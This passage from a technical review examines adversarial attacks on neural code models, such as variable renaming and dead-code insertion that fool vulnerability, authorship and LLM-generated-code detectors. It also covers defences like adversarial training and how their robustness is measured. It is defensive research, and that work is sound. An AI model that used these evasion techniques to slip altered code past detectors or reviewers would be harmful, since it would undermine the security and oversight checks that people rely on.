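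The remaining methods retrain the model on attacked functions. In adversarial training, each function contributes two equally weighted losses, one for the original and one for an attacked version, which makes training about three times slower. In adversarial fine-tuning, the model trains normally, then makes a single pass over attacked versions only.

| Defence | Clean F1 | Robustness to renaming (%) | Robustness to an added unused variable (%) |
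|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0 | 22.8 |
| Names hidden in use only | 80.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Names hidden in training and use | 90.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Outlier detection | 97.9 | 74.4 | 96.7 |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 68.8 | 99.3 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.1 | 13.6 | 31.1 |

The undefended model has an F1 of 100 because Yefet and colleagues tested only on functions that it had named correctly. The other models could therefore lose points but could not gain any by correctly naming functions that the undefended model had got wrong. Each defence probably lowers F1 by less than the table suggests.

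Robustness here is the share of correct predictions that stay correct under an attack aimed at any wrong answer, so a model can have 100% robustness and still get many functions wrong. Multiplying F1 by robustness gives a rough score under attack. Under renaming, this score is about 65 for the adversarially trained model and 90 for the model trained without names. On these figures, hiding names is better when an attacker renames a variable in more than about 15% of inputs. When the attack instead adds an unused variable, adversarial training is better whatever share of inputs is attacked. This is probably because the original names remain and the model only has to ignore the addition, whereas renaming destroys information.

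Outlier detection has the best clean F1 of the defences and needs no retraining. But Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see code2vec but not the detector, so 74.4% is optimistic for an attacker who can study both. Even when the attacker couldn't see the detector, it raised robustness to renaming from 55.7% to just 60.3% when the target prediction was `load`, compared with 88.3% for adversarial training.

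Yefet and colleagues were surprised that fine-tuning did worse than adversarial training on every measure. It lowered F1 by about 15 points and raised robustness to renaming by less than 8 points. When the attacker added an unused variable to make the model predict `run`, the fine-tuned model was easier to fool than the undefended one (56.6% robustness against 77.6%). None of the theories above requires such a loss, since adversarial training did better on both accuracy and robustness with the same architecture. The late introduction of attacked functions may not be the cause, because the fine-tuned model also saw no clean functions in its last pass and had only one pass over attacked ones, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

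Yefet and colleagues also tried restricting the model to common names, hoping it had learned these more reliably. With a vocabulary of 10,000 names, F1 fell to 92.7 and robustness to renaming was still only 6.6%, so an attacker evidently doesn't need rare names.

### Type prediction with less input and the option to abstain

In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, Bielik and Vechev (2020) studied models that predict types in JavaScript and TypeScript, such as whether an expression is a number or a string. They used 3,000 programs, a third of them for training. Their attacks renamed variables, changed constants and inserted or restructured code, always without changing the correct type. An expression counted towards robust accuracy only if none of 1,300 attempted attacks produced a wrong type.

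They first applied ordinary adversarial training to five small neural networks. The first two take the program as a sequence, and the other three take it as a graph. The last column shows what the break-even formula gives for their results.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%), standard → adversarial training | Robust accuracy (%), standard → adversarial training | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
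| LSTM | 88.2 → 87.5 | 44.9 → 51.9 | 9% |
| DeepTyper | 88.4 → 87.1 | 52.4 → 55.1 | 33% |
| GCN | 82.6 → 81.9 | 49.1 → 49.3 | 78% |
| GNT | 89.3 → 88.3 | 47.4 → 50.0 | 28% |
| GGNN | 86.7 → 86.1 | 52.1 → 57.9 | 9% |

Clean accuracy fell in all five models, by 0.6 to 1.3 points. These losses are small, but three of the models also gained little robustness, and GCN's gain is well within the variation between training runs. Adversarial training is a reasonable choice for the LSTM if one input in ten is attacked, but a poor choice for DeepTyper.

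Bielik and Vechev attribute the weak results to the amount of code the models take as input. If a prediction depends on a whole program of several hundred lines, an edit anywhere can disturb it, and training can cover only a few of the possible edits. They therefore prune the input. They represent each program as a graph whose edges connect related pieces of code, use gradients to find which pieces matter for a prediction, and keep as few kinds of edge as they can while still connecting those pieces to the expression the prediction is about. For example, to predict what `parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix)` returns, the model needs only the fact that the code calls something named `parseInt` with two arguments, so after pruning, renaming `hex` has no effect on the prediction. The rule for keeping an edge depends only on the edge's type and the kinds of syntax it joins, so an attacker cannot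 influence the pruning through the choice of names.

The second addition is an option to abstain. The model has an extra label for "no prediction", and its loss on an example is

$$-\log\left(o\,p_{\text{correct}}+p_{\text{abstain}}\right)$$

where the two *p*'s are the probabilities it gives to the correct type and to abstaining. The constant *o* starts high, which rewards attempts at an answer, and falls during training until abstaining is the safer choice on doubtful cases. Once one model has answered the cases it is sure of, the method writes those types into the program and trains another model on the rest.

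After seven or eight such rounds, the models answered about 30% of cases and were almost never wrong. GNT reached 99.93% accuracy and 99.98% robustness. However, abstaining counts as robust, so a model that never answered would score 100% on robustness. A stricter measure is how often a model keeps its correct answer under every attack. Of the cases each model answered correctly without an attack, GNT did this in 90% and GGNN in 75.5%. In nearly all the others, at least one attack made the model abstain. Whether that is acceptable depends on the tool. A code editor can leave a type blank, but a security scanner that abstains has to pass the file to someone.

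To cover the remaining cases, Bielik and Vechev trained one more model that had to answer everything. The complete GGNN system reached 87.7% clean and 67.0% robust accuracy, better on both than either standard or adversarial training alone. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, its boundary error fell from 34.6% under standard training to 20.7%, and its natural error also fell. The complete GNT system gained as much robust accuracy over standard training as GGNN did (14.9 points, from 47.4% to 62.3%) but lost 2.7 points of clean accuracy. The GGNN result supports the view that a model can become more robust without losing accuracy, at least when the correct answer depends on a small part of the program. Pruning may not account for all of the improvement, since the final model could also use the types that eight earlier models had filled in.

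## How robustness and clean accuracy are measured

A robust accuracy score depends on the attack used to measure it. The easiest way to test a hardened model is to reuse a frozen test set, which is a collection of adversarial programs made earlier against the old model. This shows whether the hardened model still fails on known adversarial programs. A tester can also attack the hardened model afresh, which is called a re-run attack, to see how it would fare against someone who keeps looking for new ones. A hardened model can do well on the frozen set and badly under the re-run attack.

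### Frozen test sets

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, introduced ALERT, an attack that renames local variables to fit the surrounding code. They fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two models pre-trained on code, for vulnerability detection, clone detection and authorship attribution (identifying who wrote a program), then attacked them with ALERT. To harden the models, they ran ALERT on the training programs, added at most one altered version of each to the training data, and fine-tuned again. The hardened CodeBERT correctly classified 87.59% of the adversarial programs that had fooled the original models, and the hardened GraphCodeBERT 92.32%.

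The original models scored 0% because the test set contained only programs that had fooled them. The paper presents both figures as gains over that 0%, but another model that makes its mistakes on different programs would also score above 0%, without any hardening.

An experiment by Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, helps estimate how far above zero the baseline should be. They attacked CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on four tasks, then tested each model on the adversarial programs that had fooled the others. Programs made with ALERT fooled a different model only about 30% of the time, although none of the models had been hardened. A fairer baseline for the ALERT results may therefore be around 70%, which would make the gains about 18 and 22 points instead of 88 and 92. The estimate is rough because the tasks differ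 and a retrained CodeBERT is more like the original CodeBERT than CodeT5 is.

The hardened models also did worse on a frozen test set from a different attack, where CodeBERT scored 67.89% and GraphCodeBERT 75.93%. That attack took its replacement names from the same pool as ALERT and differed only in how it searched that pool. The models had therefore learned something specific to the programs ALERT tends to find. Yang and colleagues give no clean accuracy for the hardened models, so their results don't measure the trade-off.

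Testing on several attacks measures robustness more completely. In *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) developed GraphCodeAttack, which inserts dead code built from patterns that influence the model's predictions. They compared models hardened with GraphCodeAttack, with ALERT and with CARROT, an attack that renames variables without requiring the names to look natural. They tested each hardened model on frozen programs from all three attacks.

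On authorship attribution, hardening with ALERT worked about as well as with GraphCodeAttack, and both worked better than CARROT. On the other two tasks, the three methods gave similar improvements. Programs from CARROT and GraphCodeAttack remained hard to defend against on authorship attribution and vulnerability detection. Testing only on ALERT's programs would have missed this. All of these programs were generated to attack the original models, so the comparison covers unfamiliar attacks but not attackers who adapt to the hardened model.

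### Re-running the attack

In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) hardened three small vulnerability-detection models, using the same collection of C functions and much the same method as ALERT's developers. They then re-ran their own attack on the hardened models. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified programs for which the attack finds a version that the model misclassifies. A query is one call to the model.

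| Model | Attack success (%), before → after hardening | Average queries per attack, before → after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 93.18 → 99.35 | 259 → 57 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.11 → 99.93 | 229 → 30 |
| CodeT5+ | 97.76 → 87.42 | 177 → 444 |

Of the three models, only CodeT5+ benefited from hardening, which cut the attack's success rate by 10.34 points and made the attack need 2.5 times as many queries. The extra queries could matter if the model runs on a server that limits them. The other two models' apparent losses may be due to chance, as Štorek and colleagues acknowledge, because the success rates before hardening had a standard deviation of about 6 points across five training runs.

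On the same task, the CodeBERT that Yang and colleagues hardened with ALERT classified 88% of its frozen test set correctly. Reusing old programs explains only part of this contrast, because the attack in *XOXO* is also stronger. In the same experiments, it succeeded against 93% of the unhardened CodeBERT's correct predictions, while ALERT succeeded against 62%.

Wen and colleagues used the same attacks for both kinds of test, which makes the comparison cleaner. They divided the test data in half, fine-tuned the models on original and adversarial programs from one half, and evaluated them on the other. The table shows four of their attacks, all of which use replacement names similar to the originals. Greedy search makes the most damaging replacement it can at each step. The genetic algorithm combines and mutates sets of replacements. ALERT tries a greedy search first, then a genetic algorithm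 if that fails. MHM proposes random replacements and decides whether to keep each one. The figures are averages over three models and four tasks.

| Attack | Change in accuracy (points) | Attack success before hardening (%) | Success on frozen test set after hardening (%) | Success of re-run attack after hardening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | +11.2 | 46.3 | 22.8 | 39.0 |
| Genetic algorithm | +11.1 | 50.6 | 22.9 | 42.9 |
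| MHM | +11.2 | 37.8 | 23.4 | 27.9 |
| ALERT | +11.5 | 49.0 | 21.6 | 38.9 |

On the frozen test set, hardening appears to halve the success rate of greedy search, a fall of 23.5 points, but the fall is only 7.3 points when the attack is run again. Across the four attacks, re-running the attacks confirmed between 28% and 69% of the improvement measured on the frozen set, with the highest share for MHM, the weakest attack. Hardening therefore helped on average, but a developer who relied on the frozen set would have overestimated the benefit by a factor of up to 3.5.

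The accuracy column is weak evidence against a trade-off. The paper does not state outright that this is accuracy on unaltered programs. Even if it is, the hardened models, unlike the original ones, had trained on half of the test data. On authorship attribution, where the original models averaged 78.5%, accuracy rose by 22.22 points with almost every attack, including one that picked names at random. That puts the hardened models at about 100%. Wen and colleagues report no model that trained for as long on the extra unaltered programs alone, so the rise could have come entirely from the additional data and training.

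### The strength of the attack

Even a re-run attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better search might find more errors. Different searches also succeed on different programs. When Wen and colleagues chose replacement names by their effect on the model's representation of the whole program, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 53.5% of programs on average. A variant of greedy search called RNNS succeeded on 51.7%, and using both raised the rate to 61.4%.

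The score also depends on which changes the attacker may make. On the task of recognising which programming problem a piece of code solves, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 72.5% of programs with random strings as names and on 56.0% with names similar to the originals. But the random strings would rarely get past a human reviewer. In a small test, each of three developers marked at least 97% of them as unnatural, compared with less than 10% of the similar names. The higher figure is more relevant for a tool that scans packages automatically, since an attacker there has no reason to choose natural names, and the lower figure is more relevant for a model that reads code after colleagues have reviewed it.

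### Ratios that hide the clean score

As a formula, the relative degradation (RD) that Liu and colleagues use for perturbed prompts is

$$\text{RD}=\frac{\text{clean}-\text{perturbed}}{\text{clean}}$$

RD measures how sensitive a model is to perturbation, but a model with a lower RD does not necessarily solve more perturbed tasks. Suppose one model scores 40 on clean prompts and 36 on perturbed ones, and another scores 30 and 28.5. The first has an RD of 10% and the second an RD of 5%, yet the first solves more tasks of both kinds.

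This matters for hardening because RD can fall when clean accuracy falls. If training lowers the first model's clean score from 40 to 38 and leaves its perturbed score at 36, its RD drops from 10% to 5.3%. In a table that listed only RD, this would look like a large gain in robustness, even though the training only made the model worse on clean prompts.

The attack success rate has the same weakness, because it is also a fraction of what the model gets right on unaltered inputs. If a program that the model already misclassifies counts as an error under attack too, then

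$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate})$$

This can also mislead in the other direction, as it does for vulnerability detection in Wen and colleagues' experiment. After hardening with greedy search, the success rate of the re-run attack rose slightly, from about 61.2% to 62.4%, which they take as a sign that retraining may have made the models more vulnerable. But accuracy also rose by 15.8 points from an average of 63.1%. If that is accuracy on unaltered programs, robust accuracy rose from about 24% to about 30%, because the increase in correct answers outweighed the slightly larger share of them that the attack could overturn.

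### Sampling error

Benchmarks for code generation are often small, so a model's score depends noticeably on which tasks they happen to contain. For a model that passes a proportion *p* of *n* tasks, the simple binomial standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 161 tasks and a pass@1 of 33%, the standard error is about 3.7 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 26% to 40%. If two models with similar scores were tested on separate sets of 161 tasks, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 5.2 points, and a clean accuracy loss of 3 or 4 points would be indistinguishable from chance.

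Testing both models on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out. Suppose a standard model solves 53 of the 161 tasks and a hardened one solves 47, a loss of 3.7 points. If the hardened model fails 10 tasks that the standard model solved and solves 4 that the standard model failed, the standard error of the difference is 2.3 points, compared with 5.2 if the models were tested on separate sets of tasks. If the hardened model loses 6 tasks and gains none, the standard error is 1.5 points.

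A simple test treats each task whose outcome changed as a coin toss, since hardening that had no effect would be equally likely to change a task either way. A split of 10 to 4 or wider would occur by chance about 18% of the time, and a split of 6 to 0 about 3% of the time. Both splits give the same totals, 53 and 47, so researchers need to publish results for each task because readers cannot run this test from the totals alone.

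Pairing also helps when each score comes from a whole experiment. Nguyen and colleagues compare two hardening methods, ALERT and CARROT, on authorship attribution and report a p-value of 0.031. Each method has six scores, from two models tested on three sets of adversarial programs. They name the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ignores pairing, but their p-values match the signed-rank test, which compares scores pair by pair. With six pairs, 0.031 is the lowest p-value the signed-rank test can give, and it occurs only when one method does better in all six. That is consistent, but six scores from two similar models are a narrow basis for choosing a hardening method.

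Language models add another source of noise because they can write a different program each time they are given the same prompt. Testers can reduce this noise by drawing several programs per task and averaging the results. If a model always solves 18% of the 161 tasks, solves another 30% half of the time, and never solves the rest, its expected pass@1 is 33%. Drawing ten programs per task instead of one reduces the standard error only from 3.7 to 3.1 points, and more draws cannot bring it below 3.0, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

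Repeated sampling helps much more in a paired comparison, where the choice of tasks matters less. If hardening left the imaginary model's chance of solving each task unchanged, a paired comparison would have a standard error of 3.1 points with one program per task and 1.0 with ten. A team that wants to detect a loss of 2 or 3 points on a small benchmark therefore needs both pairing and repeated sampling. If hardening helps on some tasks and hurts on others, it adds uncertainty that the team can reduce only by using more tasks.

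### Controls for a fair comparison

Even a precisely measured difference in robustness or clean accuracy can be attributed to the wrong cause if the hardened and standard models differ in more than their exposure to adversarial programs. Suppose a developer has 10,000 training programs and adds an adversarial version of each. One pass over the data now takes twice as many weight updates, so the standard model should make two passes over the original programs. Otherwise, the extra training may explain a change in either score.

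Both models must also train on the same number of examples. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the hardened model received labelled programs that the standard model never did. The developer could avoid this by keeping the total at 10,000 and replacing half of the programs with adversarial versions of the same programs. Both models would then learn from the same 10,000 functions and labels, and make the same number of updates in one pass. A third model trained on random alterations would show how much of any gain depends on searching for damaging ones.

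Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because the standard errors above cover the choice of tasks and the sampling of outputs but not the variation between training runs. Štorek and colleagues fine-tuned each of their unhardened models five times. The standard deviation of clean accuracy was 0.6 to 1.1 points on vulnerability detection and reached 2.1 points for CodeT5+ on clone detection. Bielik and Vechev measured losses in clean accuracy of 0.6 to 1.3 points from ordinary adversarial training, which is about the same size as these standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 1 point, five runs of each version give a standard error of 0.6 points for the difference, which is small enough to detect a loss of 2 points but not 1.

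Clean and robust scores should come from the same trained models and appear together. A developer who reports the clean score from an early epoch and the robust score from a later one describes a model that nobody can deploy. Both scores, measured before and after hardening, are also needed to calculate what share of inputs must be attacked before hardening improves overall accuracy. This share cannot be calculated for ALERT or *XOXO* because neither paper reports the clean accuracy of its hardened models.

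## How much adversarial data to include

A team that plans to train on "30% adversarial data" must decide whether 30% is the weight of the adversarial loss in the training objective or the fraction of training examples that are adversarial. It must also decide how many different adversarial examples to generate, since the same 30% could be drawn from 300 examples or 300,000. These three settings can vary independently, so a value that works well in one paper may not suit a training set-up that defines the percentage differently.

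### Weight, fraction and number

Ramakrishnan and colleagues set the weight. Their training loss is

$$\lambda L+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{adv}}$$

where *L* is the loss on the original programs and *L*<sub>adv</sub> the loss on the altered ones. They tried several values of λ and chose 0.4, which puts 60% of the weight on adversarial programs. The fraction is lower than that. Each training program contributes one original and one altered version, so only half of the versions are adversarial.

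Adversarial programs can also have more influence than their weight alone would give them, because the attack selects them for high loss. Suppose λ is 0.4 and the average loss is 0.5 on the original programs and 2 on the adversarial ones. The weighted terms are then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the adversarial programs account for 86% of the total loss. This percentage falls as the model learns to resist the attack, even though λ stays the same.

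Other developers mix original and adversarial examples and count them all equally, in which case the weight equals the fraction. More generally, if a fraction *f* of the examples is adversarial and each of them counts *r* times as much as an original, the adversarial weight is

$$\frac{fr}{fr+(1-f)}$$

Setting *f* = 0.5 and *r* = 1.5 gives the 60% weight in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' work. A team that can make only one example in ten adversarial would need *r* = 13.5 to reach the same weight, and the model might then memorise those few examples.

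Two training runs with the same weight may still give different results. In *A Comparative Study of Adversarial Training Methods for Neural Models of Source Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared methods that combine separate loss terms with methods that simply mix the examples. They tested code2seq on code summarisation and another network on authorship attribution. According to the review *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), adversarial training that started from a pre-trained model could produce more robust models than the combined-loss methods and about as robust as direct mixing, so mixing, the simpler method, seems to have done at least as well as combining losses. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples were the key to robustness and merely perturbed ones were not, so training data with 30% adversarial examples is not equivalent to data with 30% perturbed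 examples.

The fraction also depends on whether altered programs replace the originals or are added to them. If a team alters 2,500 of its 10,000 programs and discards those originals, the adversarial fraction is 25%. If it keeps the originals, the training set grows to 12,500 and the fraction is 20%. Adding one altered copy of every program brings the fraction to 50%, and a higher fraction requires several copies of each program or fewer originals. Yang and colleagues added at most one ALERT example for each training program, so their fraction could not exceed 50%. Nguyen and colleagues inserted dead code with a probability of 0.5 to balance original and altered programs, and allowed up to five insertions. Montaruli and colleagues settled on 20% for malicious packages, but that is a share of the altered packages they had generated, not of their training set.

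Generating more altered copies of training programs doesn't always help. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* (2022) applied semantics-preserving transformations to every training program, without searching for changes that would hurt the model's performance. This made the training set several times larger, but it improved CodeBERT's performance only slightly and lowered GraphCodeBERT's. The extra copies contain new ways to write the same functions, but no new functions or labels.

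The computation needed to search for adversarial changes also limits how many adversarial examples can be included. *CodeFort* (2024), a study of robust training for code generation, left adversarial training out because of it. Code generation models typically take inputs of up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the researchers estimated that an attack called CodeAttack would need at least 4,096 runs of the model for each input. Altering each example once in a training set of 30,000 would take more than 120 million runs. Random changes avoid this computation, and both sweeps below used them.

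### A sweep with perturbed prompts

Liu and colleagues varied the fraction of perturbed examples in the training data of language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The training set had 30,087 instruction-solution pairs, more than half in Python. They altered only the instructions, using nine methods that included typos, synonyms, changes of capitalisation or tense, and translation into another language and back. To compare fractions, they combined all nine methods and tested 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100%. Because results could depend on which examples were selected for a mixed training set, they made three random draws at each of the five intermediate fractions and trained a model on each draw.

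They tested the models on 161 HumanEval tasks and on 427 tasks from MBPP, another benchmark of short Python problems. They recommend perturbing 50% to 70% of the training examples. On HumanEval, fractions below 30% gave weaker gains in robustness, while fractions of 90% or more reduced accuracy. Relative degradation (RD) is the share of its clean score that a model loses under perturbation. Over the whole range, RD fell by up to 20 percentage points, and clean pass@1 fell by less than 5. For CodeGen-2B, RD changed little once the fraction passed 50%.

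Liu and colleagues also compared the original models, which they call base models, with models fine-tuned on unaltered data and models fine-tuned on data in which every instruction was perturbed. The HumanEval averages are below.

| Training | Clean pass@1 (%) | Perturbed pass@1 (%) | RD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no fine-tuning | 26.1 | 6.2 | 78.2 |
| Fine-tuned on unaltered data | 30.9 | 26.3 | 12.8 |
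| Fine-tuned on perturbed data | 29.9 | 26.8 | 8.2 |

Fine-tuning on perturbed data raised perturbed pass@1 by 20.6 points over the base models, but fine-tuning on unaltered data raised it by 20.1, so perturbing the instructions contributed only about half a point. A team that compared its adversarially trained model only with the base model would wrongly credit the perturbations with the other 20.1 points. Ordinary fine-tuning may have helped so much because the base models had learned mainly to continue existing text, while the fine-tuned ones had practised turning a description into a program.

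The contribution of perturbed data looks even less certain in the results for individual models. In each cell below, the first number comes from fine-tuning on unaltered data and the second from fine-tuning on perturbed data.

| Model | Clean pass@1 (%) | Perturbed pass@1 (%) | RD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 21.3 → 20.2 | 17.9 → 17.7 | 15.96 → 12.38 |
| StarCoder-3B | 25.3 → 24.3 | 23.6 → 23.8 | 6.72 → 2.06 |
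| CodeGen-2B | 13.8 → 14.2 | 14.3 → 14.7 | −3.62 → −3.52 |
| CodeLlama-7B, 32-bit | 35.4 → 33.0 | 25.4 → 29.3 | 28.25 → 11.21 |
| CodeLlama-7B, 16-bit | 37.9 → 37.5 | 31.3 → 33.0 | 17.41 → 12.00 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 51.5 → 50.0 | 45.2 → 42.4 | 12.23 → 15.20 |

The two CodeLlama rows, which are the same model at two levels of numerical precision, account for the whole average gain on perturbed prompts. If CodeLlama is counted once, with its two results averaged, the average gain across the five models is less than 0.1 points. CodeLlama also trained for five passes over the data, at a learning rate 50 times higher than the other models used, while they trained for two. It may have overfitted to the exact wording of the unaltered instructions, in which case perturbing them would have helped more than it would in a shorter run at a lower learning rate.

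StarCoder-1B scored lower on both clean and perturbed prompts after training on perturbed data, but its RD improved by more than 3 points because its clean score fell further. DeepSeek-Coder, the most accurate model of the group, got worse on all three measures. That is a reason for caution in applying the averages to the much stronger models of 2026, though one model isn't enough to establish that perturbed data is less useful for stronger models.

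### How well the sweep supports 50% to 70%

The clean scores are a weak basis for setting an upper limit on the fraction of adversarial data. At 100%, clean pass@1 fell by 1 point on average and by at most 2.4 points for any model, which is close to the sampling error for 161 tasks. It fell in five of the six rows, so a small real loss is plausible, but the rows aren't independent because all six use the same tasks and two use the same model.

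The robustness results give little more reason to stop at 70%. For CodeLlama-7B, Liu and colleagues report that a fraction of 70% lowered RD by 19.62 compared with training on unaltered data. If this is in percentage points, as their summary implies, RD was about 8.6% at a fraction of 70% and 11.2% at 100%. Elsewhere they describe the same reduction as relative, which would put RD at about 22.7% for the 70% fraction and make 100% the better choice. They also found that robustness didn't rise or fall steadily with the fraction, and that it varied with the random draw of perturbed examples. The sweep is better evidence that 10% is too little for this kind of noise than that 90% is too much.

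The type of perturbation mattered at least as much as the fraction for StarCoder-1B, the model with the most detailed results. Its clean pass@1 was 21.3% after fine-tuning on unaltered data. When every instruction was perturbed, it was 20.7% with changes to whole sentences, 17.9% with changes to characters and 17.1% with changes to words. Training on all the types together gave 20.2%. That mixture helped with typos, raising the score on prompts with altered characters from 14.3% to 16.6%. On a test set with every type of perturbation, none of the perturbed training sets beat the unaltered one.

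The statistical tests are inconclusive. Across six models and four test sets, fine-tuning on mixed perturbations lowered RD significantly compared with fine-tuning on unaltered data (*p* = 0.00085). But the 24 pairs reuse the same six models, so they provide less evidence than 24 independent pairs would. On the test set with mixed perturbations, which Liu and colleagues consider the most realistic, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.16), with only six pairs to compare.

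These perturbations were all random changes to prompts, and the best fraction might differ for resisting attacks found by search. Liu and colleagues did not perturb function or variable names, and they note that their results may differ for models above 8 billion parameters. Preliminary tests on Java and C++ also showed notable drops in performance.

### More data at the same fraction

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the number of examples separately. They fixed the perturbed fraction at 60%, a value in the middle of their recommended range that they had not tested in their sweep, and changed the training set to a quarter, half, two times or three times its original size. The two smaller sets lowered clean accuracy by 15% to 25% on average and raised RD by 20% to 40%. Doubling the set to 60,174 examples reduced RD by 25% to 35% on average for four of the six models, with little change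 in clean accuracy. Tripling the original set usually brought no further benefit and sometimes lowered accuracy, though CodeGen-2B kept becoming more robust.

They suggest that a very large set dilutes the informative perturbations. Repeated examples are another possible explanation. When the set is three times the original size, the 40% that is unaltered comes to about 36,100 examples, but the source contains only 30,087. Unless the extra examples came from elsewhere, at least 6,000 were repeats.

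The benefit of doubling may also have little to do with perturbation. A model that makes two passes over twice as many examples gets twice as many weight updates, and every larger set contained more unaltered examples as well as more perturbed ones. The study's only unaltered training set was the original size, so the results don't separate these causes.

### A sweep with missing and substituted words

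*Enhancing Robustness of AI Offensive Code Generators via Data Augmentation* (2023) describes a similar sweep for models that translate English descriptions into assembly code. The dataset had 5,900 descriptions, each paired with shellcode, the code that attackers load into vulnerable applications. The researchers perturbed 0, 25, 50 or 100% of the training descriptions. Each perturbed description replaced its original, so the training set stayed the same size.

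The study tested word substitution and word omission separately. Substitution replaced about 10% of the words in a description with similar ones. Omission removed all the verbs, all the words for structures such as "register", or all the names. Three people checked whether each generated program did what the original description specified. The table shows the percentage of correct programs when every test description was perturbed.

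| Perturbation | Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Seq2Seq | 51 | 52 | 57 | 57 |
| Substitution | CodeBERT | 49 | 62 | 66 | 64 |
| Substitution | CodeT5+ | 42 | 63 | 62 | 67 |
| Omission | Seq2Seq | 33 | 38 | 39 | 40 |
| Omission | CodeBERT | 32 | 45 | 46 | 48 |
| Omission | CodeT5+ | 37 | 46 | 47 | 47 |

In five of the six rows, a 25% fraction gave more than 70% of the largest gain. The exception was Seq2Seq with substitutions, which gained 1 point at 25% and 6 points at 50%. The researchers favour fractions of at least 50%, but going from 50% to 100% changed most scores by 2 points or less. With 590 test descriptions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so only CodeT5+'s 5-point gain with substitutions stands out.

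Perturbed data made a much larger difference here than in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. CodeT5+ gained up to 25 points over the same model trained on unaltered descriptions. This may be partly because each model was trained on only one kind of perturbation and then tested only on examples with that same kind. Users' requests would be more varied, and most might contain no perturbation.

Omission also limits accuracy at any fraction of adversarial data, because a description without a register's name may not contain enough information to produce the right instruction. The researchers kept only perturbed descriptions that a language model rated as close in meaning to the original, which excluded about a quarter of the descriptions without names. Even so, no model exceeded 48% on descriptions with omissions, while the best scored 69% on the originals.

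The researchers measured clean accuracy at only one of the perturbed fractions, 50%, so the sweep doesn't show which fraction gives the best trade-off. Substitutions at 50% also improved accuracy on unaltered descriptions, which is encouraging for a half-and-half mixture, but 25% or 100% might have done as well or better.

### Adversarial examples from a tenth of the training set

Training may need fewer adversarial examples if they are found by search rather than made by random changes, since each one targets a weakness of the model. Yin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a mixture with 30% adversarial examples in *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training*. Their model, CodeGPTSensor+, classifies functions as written by a person or by a language model. The original version, CodeGPTSensor, was very accurate on unmodified code, but changing a `for` loop to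 a `while` loop or renaming one variable could make it classify machine-written code as human-written with at least 99.9% confidence.

Yin and colleagues attacked the trained detector on a random 10% of the training programs. Their attack, MIST, starts with 30 altered versions of a program, then repeatedly combines and changes them. It favours versions that lower the detector's confidence in the right answer, use names similar to the originals and require few edits. The first version that fools the detector goes into the training data, or the most damaging one if none succeeds. The researchers then fine-tuned the detector for one epoch on 70% original and 30% adversarial programs.

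The fraction of a training set that is adversarial doesn't determine how many adversarial examples were generated. If a training set kept every original program and added one adversarial example for each of a tenth of them, only 9% of it would be adversarial. To reach 30%, the researchers would have had to use each adversarial example about four times or keep fewer than a quarter of the originals. Their description of the mixture fits either method. A team that copied the 30% but generated an example for every program would do ten times as much searching as the researchers did.

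| Language | Clean accuracy (%), before → after | Attacked accuracy (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 96.7 → 97.0 | 32.5 → 94.4 |
| Python | 99.2 → 99.2 | 26.0 → 96.9 |

Clean accuracy didn't fall in either language. On Java, the detector caught 97.3% of machine-written functions, down from 97.6%, but 96.7% of its accusations were correct, up from 95.9%. A university looking for students who submit generated code might welcome that change, because it means fewer false accusations.

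These results are good evidence that a detector can learn to resist a particular attack from a small sample of its training programs. However, the scores under attack probably overstate its resistance to a new attack, because both detectors were tested on the same altered programs, which MIST had generated. In a separate experiment with a different training set, detectors hardened with MIST also did well on Python programs from another attack, MOAA. The CodeGPTSensor model reached 96.1% accuracy. This test set was also frozen, since its programs had fooled the original detector.

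Yin and colleagues tried only one mixture. They sampled 10% of the programs to limit computation and preserve accuracy on ordinary code, but they did not test whether 5% would have been enough or 50% would have done harm. A loss of accuracy would also be hard to measure on this task, since the Python detector was already right 99.2% of the time. A code generator with a pass@1 of 40% might respond quite differently to the same fraction.

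### Keeping some ordinary code

Two studies from 2026 included original data alongside the adversarial examples. One of them, *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, fine-tuned models on the full original training data plus adversarial examples. It reported no noticeable drop in performance on clean data for clone detection, vulnerability detection or code summarisation. Robustness, measured on frozen test sets, improved less for summarisation than for the other two tasks.

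*Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) compares training on a mixture of adversarial and ordinary data with training on adversarial data alone. A code search model retrieves code that matches a question in ordinary language, and an attacker can alter irrelevant code so that the model ranks it highly. The researchers fine-tuned one model only on examples that used such altered code as wrong answers, and another on a mixture that also included batches of ordinary search data. The mixture gave the better balance, with high retrieval performance and improved resistance to a fixed set of attacks. This is consistent with the result for code2vec, which lost about 15 points of F1 after a last pass over attacked functions only.

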